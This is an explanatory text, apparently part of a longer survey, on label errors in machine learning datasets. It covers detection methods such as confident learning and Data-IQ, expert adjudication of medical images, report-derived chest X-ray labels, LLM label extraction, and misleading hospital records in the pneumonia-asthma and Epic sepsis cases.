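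Errors with a pattern can also reduce accuracy more than random ones. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports experiments in which a model received labelled examples in its prompt. When 30% of the available examples had wrong labels, accuracy fell by 3.9 points if the wrong labels were random and by 7.0 points if they came from the three classes most similar to the true one. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points more when the errors used the same wrong class every time than when they were spread over several classes.

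### Correct labels that look wrong

Confident learning flagged photo 10 because the model predicted eczema. But the photo might show psoriasis in a skin fold, where the disease often lacks its usual scales. If the dataset contains few such cases, the model will give the correct label a low probability, and the calculation can't distinguish that label from a labeling error.

In the 2021 audit, confident learning flagged a correctly labelled aeroplane because the photograph was taken from the cockpit, looking out at the runway. It also had trouble with sarcastic Amazon reviews, since a one-star review may consist largely of praise. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) explains that a model's confidence rises slowly on difficult examples, so their loss stays high even when their labels are right. On CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*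 (2021) found that the errors people recognised did not match well with those that confident learning flagged.

In medical records, the problem is worse because similar patients can have different outcomes. Seedat, Bica and colleagues (2022), in *Data-IQ*, proposed a method that sorts records into easy, ambiguous and hard ones instead of into right and wrong. It saves copies of the model at several points in training and notes the probability that each copy gives to the patient's recorded outcome. If q(e) is that probability in copy e, and there are E copies:

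confidence = the average of q(e) over the E copies

uncertainty = the average of q(e) × (1 − q(e)) over the E copies

Suppose four copies of the model assign probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95 to a patient's recorded outcome. The confidence is 0.90 and the uncertainty about 0.09, so the record is easy. Probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 produce the same low uncertainty but a confidence of only 0.10, which makes the record hard, because all four copies assign a higher probability to the opposite outcome. If all four probabilities are 0.50, the uncertainty reaches its maximum of 0.25 and the record is ambiguous. A record with uncertainty below the dataset's median is easy if its confidence is above an upper cut-off and hard if its confidence is below a lower one. All other records are ambiguous.

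An older method, Data Maps, measures how much the probability varies between copies of the model. If a patient's probability is 0.50 in every copy, Data Maps would not class the record as ambiguous. Data-IQ's scores were also more consistent than those from Data Maps when Seedat and colleagues switched between kinds of model.

Researchers tested Data-IQ on records of Covid-19 patients in Brazil, prostate cancer patients in the United States and Britain, seriously ill hospital patients, and fetal heart monitoring. The group it classed as hard generally contained severely ill patients who survived and mildly ill patients who died. These patients' records may be accurate. If 80 of 100 severely ill patients die and a team deletes the 20 survivors as probable errors, the model will learn that such patients always die.

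Ambiguous patients had similar records but different outcomes, which suggests that the records lacked some relevant measurement. Adding informative features made the ambiguous group smaller, whereas adding more patients could enlarge it. Removing ambiguous patients from the training data improved predictions when a model trained in one country was used in the other. Doing so may help a model transfer, but it does not help doctors treat such patients. Seedat and colleagues recommend that domain experts check the groups, particularly in healthcare.

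### Does automatic cleaning improve the model?

Finding errors is useful only if the corrected data lead to better predictions. In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested this on 14 real datasets with seven kinds of model. For each combination, they split the data into training and test sets in 20 ways and checked whether cleaning made a statistically significant difference. For missing values, they compared deleting incomplete records with filling the gaps.

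| Fault | Cleaning helped | No significant difference | Cleaning harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Outliers | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent spellings | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 67% | 22% |
| Wrong training labels | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Wrong test labels | 75% | 18% | 8% |

Cleaning training labels with cleanlab hurt slightly more often than it helped. Removing duplicates sometimes hurt because the software also deleted records that only looked alike. A sophisticated statistical program for filling in missing values was not clearly better than simple substitutes such as the median.

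The high success rate for test labels is weaker evidence than it seems. If software changes test labels to match a model's predictions, other models that make similar predictions will score higher without having improved. Even the comparison for training labels was not fully independent, because it used a test set that cleanlab had cleaned.

Only one of the datasets, on clothing, had real label errors. In the others, Li and colleagues had flipped 5% of the labels in some or all classes. On the clothing data, automatic cleaning made results worse in 9 of 14 tests and better in 3. Correcting the labels by hand worked better than the best automatic method. On three datasets with inconsistent spellings, however, hand-written rules were no better than automatic cleaning.

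Northcutt and colleagues had more success with Amazon reviews. They trained a simple model on a million reviews, about 24% of which they estimated had wrong star ratings. Removing the reviews that confident learning flagged raised accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8% on a separate test set whose labels they had not changed. But they had built the training set by adding reviews their methods had found suspicious, so it contained unusually many of the errors these methods can detect.

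### Results on medical images

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, report that confident learning flags few correct labels on medical images but misses many wrong ones. To find more of the wrong labels, they use the numbers that a neural network computes just before its final answer, which contain more information than the answer itself. Their method models each class's numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, then flags an image if its numbers fit the other class's distribution much better than that of its labeled class. In one example, retraining on the corrected labels reduced test errors by 33.8%.

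*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents a faster check than confident learning. It needs only the trained model and takes 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, while confident learning trains four more models, which takes about 23 minutes on a graphics processor. When the errors were concentrated in particular wrong classes, the new check also separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning in every run.

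Such methods still depend on the labels they are checking. In Chaudhry and colleagues' method, the guttate photographs would lie inside the eczema cloud, because the program builds the clouds from the given labels. Many tests do not reveal this weakness because researchers insert the errors at random. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction*, for example, shuffled labels and then tried to find the wrong ones. Even in this easier test, detection could become biased towards wrongly labelled positive cases as the errors increased.

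Some teams also use the software to change the test labels. *Optimizing CNN-Based Diagnosis of Knee Osteoarthritis* used cleanlab to relabel X-rays in the training, validation and test sets, on the grounds that more consistent labels would make the assessment more reliable. The final score then partly measures how closely one model's predictions match another's.

In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from errors already in a public dataset. The dataset contains 16,577 photographs of 114 skin diseases, with diagnoses taken from the captions of two online atlases. The team asked 933 medical crowd workers whether each diagnosis was clearly wrong, and three dermatologists checked a sample of the answers. By this standard, 32% of the labels were wrong.

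Confident learning found wrong labels no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The best method reached only 0.58, and at most 35% of the 100 labels that each method ranked as most suspicious were wrong, hardly more than in a random sample. A model has little chance of learning what each disease looks like from an average of about 145 photographs when many diseases look alike. The best method did far better at finding near-duplicate photographs, which takes no knowledge of dermatology, with an AUROC of 0.92 and no false alarms in its first 1,000 pairs.

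The low scores for wrong labels may also reflect an unreliable reference standard. The three dermatologists' agreement score was 0.42 for which diagnoses were clearly wrong and 0.91 for duplicates, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority verdict matched the crowd's on only 67% of the diagnoses they checked.

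## Specialists label medical images: retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Like the dermatologists who checked the skin photographs, eye doctors often disagree about what a picture shows. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google, 2017) examines this disagreement in photographs of the retina. It describes how specialists discussed the disputed photographs until they agreed, and how well a model then matched the agreed labels.

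### Why eye doctors disagree

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of vision loss. Doctors grade it from a photograph as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In earlier studies, agreement between graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

An early sign of diabetic retinopathy is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel that looks like a red dot. Graders overlook these dots or mistake specks of dust on the camera lens for them. They also confuse them with small bleeds, and in an eye with no other signs, that mistake can change the grade between "mild" and "moderate". Krause and colleagues compared the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists with the final agreed grades on 1,813 photographs and found 193 differences. A retina specialist attributed 36% of these to missed microaneurysms,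 20% to dust and other artefacts, and 16% to confusing microaneurysms with bleeds. Dust on a lens can appear in many pictures, so mistaking it for disease can become a systematic label error.

To settle the grades, three retina specialists first judged every photograph alone. They then went back over each one on which they differed, partly in their own time and partly in live meetings, until all three accepted the same grade. This procedure is called adjudication. It also produced sharper definitions, since the specialists, like the steel plant's inspectors, had been working to different rules. For swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted any fatty deposit within two disc diameters of the centre, while the protocol said one. (The disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.)

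The table compares each way of grading with the adjudicated result, for disease that is moderate or worse.

| Grader | Diseased eyes found (sensitivity) | Other eyes cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| One general ophthalmologist | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of three general ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| One retina specialist | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

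Even the majority vote of the retina specialists missed about one case in eight. Voting works well against random errors, but if only one grader in three notices a faint dot, the other two outvote the correct answer. In a discussion, that grader can point to the dot. The results fit this explanation, since the majority had called 80 photographs healthy that all three specialists later agreed showed disease, and had made the opposite error on only nine.

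The table is also evidence against relying on the most specialised doctor available. Three general ophthalmologists voting together found more disease than any one retina specialist, but also raised slightly more false alarms. The retina specialists had an advantage in this comparison because their own discussions set the reference standard. All six were eye doctors, so the comparison doesn't show how well laypeople would do.

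### What the adjudicated grades did for the model

Adjudicating a large dataset takes too much time. The training set held 1,665,151 photographs with ordinary grades from a screening programme, ophthalmologists and trainees. The specialists adjudicated only 3,737 others, 0.22% as many. The team used these as a validation set for choosing settings, such as input image size and network type, and not for training the model's parameters. The specialists adjudicated another 1,958 photographs for the final test.

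Krause and colleagues scored three versions of the model on the test photographs, first against the majority vote of the retina specialists and then against the adjudicated grades. These are the AUROCs for moderate or worse disease:

| Model | Majority vote as the standard | Adjudication as the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| The same with larger input images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
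| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Each row shows one model with two sets of test labels, so any difference within a row comes from the labels alone. Replacing the majority-vote labels with adjudicated ones lowered the earlier model's score by 0.010 and left the final model's score unchanged. The improvement from the earlier model to the final one is therefore 0.034 by majority vote and 0.044 by adjudication. Nearly a quarter of the larger improvement appears only with the adjudicated grades, and this part is a real gain if those grades are closer to the truth.

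The remaining 0.034 appears under either standard, but it is unclear how much of it came from the adjudicated validation set. The final model also used larger input images, a newer type of network, far more training photographs and the combined predictions of ten networks. Even the rebuilt earlier model apparently used the adjudicated set to decide when to stop training, so the table includes no model developed without it. Krause and colleagues write that a small set of adjudicated grades allowed "substantial improvements", but their comparison cannot establish this. A cleaner experiment would have repeated the same search for settings using majority-vote grades for the same 3,737 photographs.

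One of their results does show how such a set could help. For mild or worse disease, larger input images raised the AUROC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 0.01 against the majority vote. A microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less in the small images and nearly seven in the large ones. A model that detects microaneurysms is scored as wrong if the graders who set the reference labels missed them. A team that relied on voted grades would therefore have seen little reason to use the larger images.

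The final model found 97.1% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease and cleared 92.3% of the others. On the five-step scale, its grades agreed with the adjudicated grades about as well as a single ophthalmologist's did.

Google Research later applied the method to X-rays. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes models that detect collapsed lungs, fractures and two other kinds of finding. The team tested the models on thousands of images that panels of radiologists had adjudicated.

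### Labels taken from radiology reports

ChestX-ray14, the best-known public collection of chest X-rays, took much less work to label. The US National Institutes of Health released it in 2017 with 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Software labeled the images by searching the radiologists' written reports for 14 conditions, and no one checked the labels image by image.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined samples of the images and found that the labels did not accurately reflect them. The share of positive labels he judged correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. Some errors came from the wording of the reports. "Emphysema", for example, can mean a lung disease or air trapped under the skin, and the software mixed up the two.

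Other errors would have occurred even if the reports had been read perfectly, because a radiologist writes a report to answer a colleague's question and may leave out whatever the colleague already knows or does not need. Oakden-Rayner's relabelling of MURA, a collection of limb X-rays marked "normal" or "abnormal", is consistent with this explanation. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* reports that the original labels marked 92% of the images with fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of those with worn joints, which are common and seldom urgent.

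He assessed ChestX-ray14 by himself, using reduced copies of the images and no patient histories. The radiologists who wrote the reports would normally have had the full images and the reason for the scan. Still, a wider comparison supports him. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) compared the ChestX-ray14 labels with three sets of labels that experts had made from the same images. Agreement was moderate at best, and for pneumonia it ranged from none to slight. This is partly because doctors usually need more than an X-ray to diagnose pneumonia, so even careful reading of the images would not settle every case.

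### The patients without a chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by passing a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out. A radiologist reviewing the mistakes of a pneumothorax detector trained on ChestX-ray14 noticed that many of the cases it had missed had no drain.

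Oakden-Rayner then marked each pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not. According to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 80% had one. The detector's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The detector therefore ranked an untreated case below a random negative image 23% of the time, compared with 6% for a treated case.

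This is probably because the model had partly learned to detect the chest drain, a tube that is easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the model is least useful for the patients who most need it, those who could die from an undetected pneumothorax.

Correcting the labels would not stop the model from using chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. A patient with a drain usually has a pneumothorax, or had one recently, so the model can learn the shortcut even when the labels are right. An ordinary held-out test set would not expose the problem either, because patients from the same hospital have drains just as often. To find it, someone has to separate the cases with drains from those without, and the dataset has no label for drains. A layperson would see the drain as just another tube on the X-ray.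 Recognizing it as a possible shortcut requires knowing that drains are inserted after the diagnosis, which is domain expertise that any nurse on a chest ward has.

Software can do part of this work. Oakden-Rayner's team also grouped the pneumothorax images with a simple clustering program that used the detector's internal numbers. In the group with few errors, 84% of the images showed a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors. A person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference, but would still have needed to know what the drain was for to see why it mattered. The same program did not separate the limb X-rays into useful groups.

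Later work has extended the automatic search. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used programs that look for groups with unusually high error rates, and the results again pointed to chest drains. Drains also helped explain why pneumothorax detectors had performed differently for men and women, since the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data by drains. However, the researchers already knew of the earlier findings about drains and had drain labels to check against, so this was not an independent discovery. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a general difficulty with clustering. Training pushes a network to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a machine took the image, so groups that differ only in this way may not separate in the network's internal numbers.

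### Mpox photographs from the web

The labels in ChestX-ray14 at least came from radiologists' reports. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, a team collected skin photographs by searching Google, including some from commercial photo libraries. It gathered 43 images of mpox (then called monkeypox), 47 of chickenpox, 17 of measles and 54 of normal skin. The team wrote that expert doctors had analysed its procedure, but did not say how. In *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images*, Vega, Schneider and Satagopam (2023) found no sign that medical experts had reviewed the images, and no record of the patients' age or skin colour.

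The original team had reported an accuracy of 97% in telling mpox from chickenpox and 88% in telling it from everything else. Vega and colleagues covered the blisters and rashes with rectangles and trained the same kind of network on the covered images. It still reached 94% and 91%. Because the accuracy was about as high without the lesions, the original results don't show that the model can recognise the disease. It may be using the background, the part of the body or the style of the photograph. Vega and colleagues did not rule out that the position and size of the rectangles also gave clues to the diagnosis.

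Vega and colleagues, who work in bioinformatics, did not need a dermatologist to expose this fault. They borrowed the idea from a critique of Covid-19 detectors in which the lungs in chest X-rays were blacked out. Repairing the dataset, however, requires patients whose diagnosis a doctor or a laboratory has confirmed. By the time Vega and colleagues exposed the fault, other researchers had cited or used the collection, some of them in peer-reviewed journals.

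### Labels from people without medical training

Marking drains is fairly easy once somebody knows that they matter. Two members of Cheplygina's team with a background in data science but not medicine studied published guidelines and then independently labelled 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images. The team kept the 3,543 on which both were certain, trained a drain detector on these labels, and tested it against a radiologist's labels for other patients. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.90 against the radiologist's labels and 0.92 against the non-specialists' own.

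In PadChest, a Spanish collection, the same two people labelled four kinds of tube. Their labels agreed with the existing ones, which came from radiology reports, with a kappa of 0.91 for breathing tubes in the neck and 0.72 for chest drains. Agreement was moderate for the other two kinds.

Cheplygina and colleagues also cite a survey of 57 papers on crowdsourcing in medical imaging, most of which found it workable, often for tasks such as tracing an outline. But such papers frequently left out how they had recruited and trained the workers. The two annotators of the drains had prepared much more than a paid crowd worker is likely to. The team advises against using such labels to decide which model is better.

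These successes involve features that a careful person can learn to see. Diagnosis is harder to delegate. In the skin photograph study, for example, the medical crowd workers often disagreed with the dermatologists. The vote of the three general ophthalmologists comes closest to a success with pooled diagnostic labels here, but they are specialists by ordinary standards. So pooling can make up for a difference in rank between doctors, but there is much less reason to think it can replace medical training.

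### Language models that read the reports

Many errors in report-based labels came from misreading the reports, and language models are good at reading. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a hospital in Boston. The report listed pneumonia as the reason for the scan but concluded that nothing suggested it. The older, rule-based software still labelled the image "pneumonia".

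Two radiologists reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford. Each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either set. These figures somewhat understate agreement, because the researchers had treated the label "lung lesion" as "lung cancer", and the radiologists rejected most of those labels. Without that category, agreement was between 52% and 65%. Most of the disputed CheXpert labels arose because the software had misread the original reports. At least one radiologist disputed the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and in 64 of those cases the report supported the radiologist.

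Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, without special training, to label German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. A medical student, supervised by a radiologist, compared the labels with the reports and found 98.6% of them correct. Each report had 25 to 29 labels, most of them presumably "absent", and only between 71% and 86% of reports were labelled without a mistake. GPT-4o flagged uncertainty in only 48 of the 78 elbow reports from the team's own hospital in which the radiologist had expressed it. The missed cases did no measurable harm to the image models trained on the labels, which performed equally well whether the team counted doubtful findings as present or absent.

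A newer model produced more accurate labels than those already in a public dataset. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to label the 24,434 usable reports in CT-RATE, a collection of chest CT scans with labels for 18 abnormalities. Its labels agreed with the existing ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 cases. On 100 other reports that radiologists had labelled in full, the existing labels had an average F1 score of 93.8%, and GPT-5.4's scored 95.1%. (F1 combines the share of real findings that the labels include with the share of labelled findings that are real.) A majority vote of three language models raised the score to 96.0%.

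The old and new labels for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) agreed only 79.4% of the time, the lowest rate for any label. Many reports mentioned nodes a few millimetres across, which the existing labels sometimes counted as disease. The radiologists agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 such disagreements, but someone still has to decide how large a node must be to count as disease. Doctors also set the rules in the German project, where a radiologist with 12 years' experience listed the findings for the model to fill in.

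Both studies checked labels against the reports. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes the harder task of checking labels against the images. GPT-4o extracted the findings from chest X-ray reports, and a smaller model sorted them into 12 categories. Seventeen chest radiologists from four countries then judged the labels of 1,000 X-rays without seeing the reports. Three radiologists reviewed each X-ray.

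| Study | Who or what labelled | Judged against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | GPT-4o | The reports, checked by a supervised medical student | 98.6% of labels correct |
| Yamagishi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | The reports, labelled by radiologists | F1 of 95.1%, against 93.8% for the existing labels |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4o and Phi-4-Reasoning | The images, judged by three radiologists each | Most of the three fully agreed on 381 of 1,000 X-rays |

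The count of 619 other X-rays in the last row overstates the language models' failures. The team counted "agree mostly" as disagreement, because the radiologists had not used the options consistently, and one doubtful finding was enough to disqualify a whole set of labels. The team had also deliberately chosen many X-rays with several findings. The radiologists disagreed among themselves too, most of all on airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, where kappa was 0.484. Even a label that matches its report perfectly may not match what another radiologist sees in the image. A better language model can remove misreadings of the report, but it cannot recover anything the report omits.

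Even a few remaining errors matter if the labels serve as a test set, as Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found by simulation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a language model labels all of them correctly but also gives the disease to 10% of the healthy patients. The test set then has 100 true cases and 90 false ones. A perfect detector finds the 100 and appears to have missed the 90, so its measured sensitivity is 100/190, or 53%. In general, if a share π of patients have the disease, and the labels have sensitivity s and specificity c, then

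measured sensitivity of a perfect detector = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

With a specificity of 99%, the measured sensitivity in the example rises to 92%. For rare diseases, false positives in the labels therefore cause most of the error in measured sensitivity, and experts' time is best spent checking the positive labels in the test set.

Researchers still use ChestX-ray14, but they now tend to check their results against better labels. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) cites Oakden-Rayner's findings about images taken after treatment and therefore repeats its main test on a second collection, in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax by hand.

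## Accurate hospital records that mislead: pneumonia, sepsis and health spending

Correct labels do not guarantee a safe model. A hospital's records can accurately show who died, when a doctor ordered antibiotics and what a patient's care cost, but a model trained on them can still mislead its users because doctors' decisions and patients' access to doctors shaped the records. Relabelling does not fix this, since the labels are already right.

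### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one dataset, neural networks ranked patients by risk much better than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77.

Another program in the comparison produced readable rules, one of which said that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule described the past correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would have sent asthma patients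 home without the care that had kept earlier patients alive.

The label recorded whether patients died under the care they actually received, but the hospital needed to know whether they would die if it sent them home. For asthma patients, these two risks differed greatly.

As with the chest drains, a held-out test set would not have exposed the problem, because its asthma patients had received intensive care too. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) illustrated this with an imaginary model trained on a million patients that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on test data. He said nobody should use it on patients until a human expert could understand and edit it.

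The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to remove it by changing the data, each with a drawback. Leaving asthma patients out of the training set would give the model no evidence about them. Deleting the asthma column might leave part of the pattern in related features, such as wheezing. Relabelling every asthma patient as having died would make the model rate them as high risk, but the labels would no longer distinguish patients who needed care from those who died.

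The project could have accepted one of these repairs, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what other, similar patterns they contained. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single number that they could find and change.

### A model that doctors can read and edit

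Twenty years later, Caruana's team returned to one of the project's datasets, which described 14,199 patients with 46 features each. They used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

log odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here b is a baseline, and each fⱼ is a curve that the program fits to the data. Log odds are another way of writing a probability. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, and a feature that adds 1 raises the risk to 23%. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. A doctor can view each term as a graph, where values above zero raise the risk and values below zero lower it.

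Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. Its AUROC on the test patients was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two methods that are hard to read.

The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. A doctor can delete the asthma term from the model or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how much asthma raises the risk, which the records can hardly provide because they contain little evidence of how asthma patients fare without intensive care. The case shows that doctors could find and remove a dangerous pattern, but Caruana and colleagues did not test an edited model on patients, so it does not show how many lives the change would save.

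The graphs also exposed faults that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly because such patients also get earlier or more intensive care. Caruana's team left this for further investigation. The heart rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the dataset contained no values in that range. Somebody had apparently recorded every normal heart rate as zero, which affected the records of 91% of patients.

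Relying on experts made the model slightly worse in one case. For the original project, doctors had divided age, blood test results and other measurements into medically meaningful ranges. When Caruana's team trained their model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. The program drew most of the curves better than the doctors could, but it took medical knowledge to see that the asthma curve, which fitted the data well, was unsafe to act on.

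Reading every term in a model is practical only if the model is small. The same team built a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, too many for any doctor to check carefully. They suggest sorting the terms by importance, which helps, but a dangerous pattern that affects few patients could still rank near the bottom.

### When a warning comes after the doctor has acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff about patients at risk. One of the most common programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems released in 2018. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

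No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers derive the label from several entries in the patient's record. The widely used Sepsis-3 definition requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. In practice, researchers count an infection as suspected if staff ordered a culture (a lab test for microbes in blood or another body fluid) and gave antibiotics, so the label depends partly on the doctors' judgment.

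The timing of the label creates another difficulty. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00. At 10:00 a doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics. At 11:00 a test shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the definition of sepsis. Antibiotics raise the model's risk score, which goes from 3 at 9:45 to 9 at 10:15. If the alert threshold is 6, a researcher who counts every score before 11:00 will credit the model with a warning 45 minutes ahead, even though the doctor had already suspected sepsis before the alert.

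Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. They measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cutoff time, then repeated the test with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients.

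| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the definition, so the usual test included many scores that could reflect what staff already suspected. Blood culture orders made the largest difference. The AUROC was 0.53 when only scores from before the culture order counted, whereas excluding scores after an order for fluids barely changed the result of the usual test.

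Leakage explains only part of the fall. The model also has less information earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders when staff first acted, compared with 79 by the time they met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.09 of that loss came from the earlier timing and the other 0.06 from the model's dependence on doctors' actions.

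Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and reported benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Such benefits are possible even given the finding that the model could not spot patients whom nobody yet suspected of having sepsis, because an alert might prompt a busy team to act sooner on a suspicion it already had.

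Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined AUROC of 0.65 across three external tests covering 922,754 cases, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes how results also differed among nine hospitals.

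### The second version and its latest test

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the retrained version at four health systems and found that it performed better than the old one at all four. It kept nearly all its accuracy when they counted only scores from before the doctors' first order. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently at a Boston-area hospital group, so that its scores could not influence the staff. In the most recent test, published in June 2026 as *Patient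 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues also ran the model silently, but used the general version that Epic supplies before any local retraining.

| Study | Hospital visits | AUROC, one score per visit | AUROC before staff acted | AUROC, every prediction judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.75–0.85 |
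| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.75 before a lactate order; no fall before cultures or antibiotics | 0.84 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | Not tested | 0.62 |

The last column matters because staff see alerts one at a time. A test that uses one score per visit usually takes the highest. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest in the whole visit. This leaves out false alarms from earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave quickly (after a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), so the model has little time to raise a false alarm about them.

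Tuttle and colleagues then tested how well the score at each hour predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24. They also tried silencing the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, which meant that an early false alarm could suppress a later correct one. With this added, the AUROC was 0.53.

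The other two studies found much better results for individual predictions. Local retraining probably explains some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also scored each hour of the stay separately and averaged the results, so the model's score could not benefit from the fact that most sepsis starts soon after arrival.

The choice of sepsis definition also affected the results. When Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same patients and the same scores, the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

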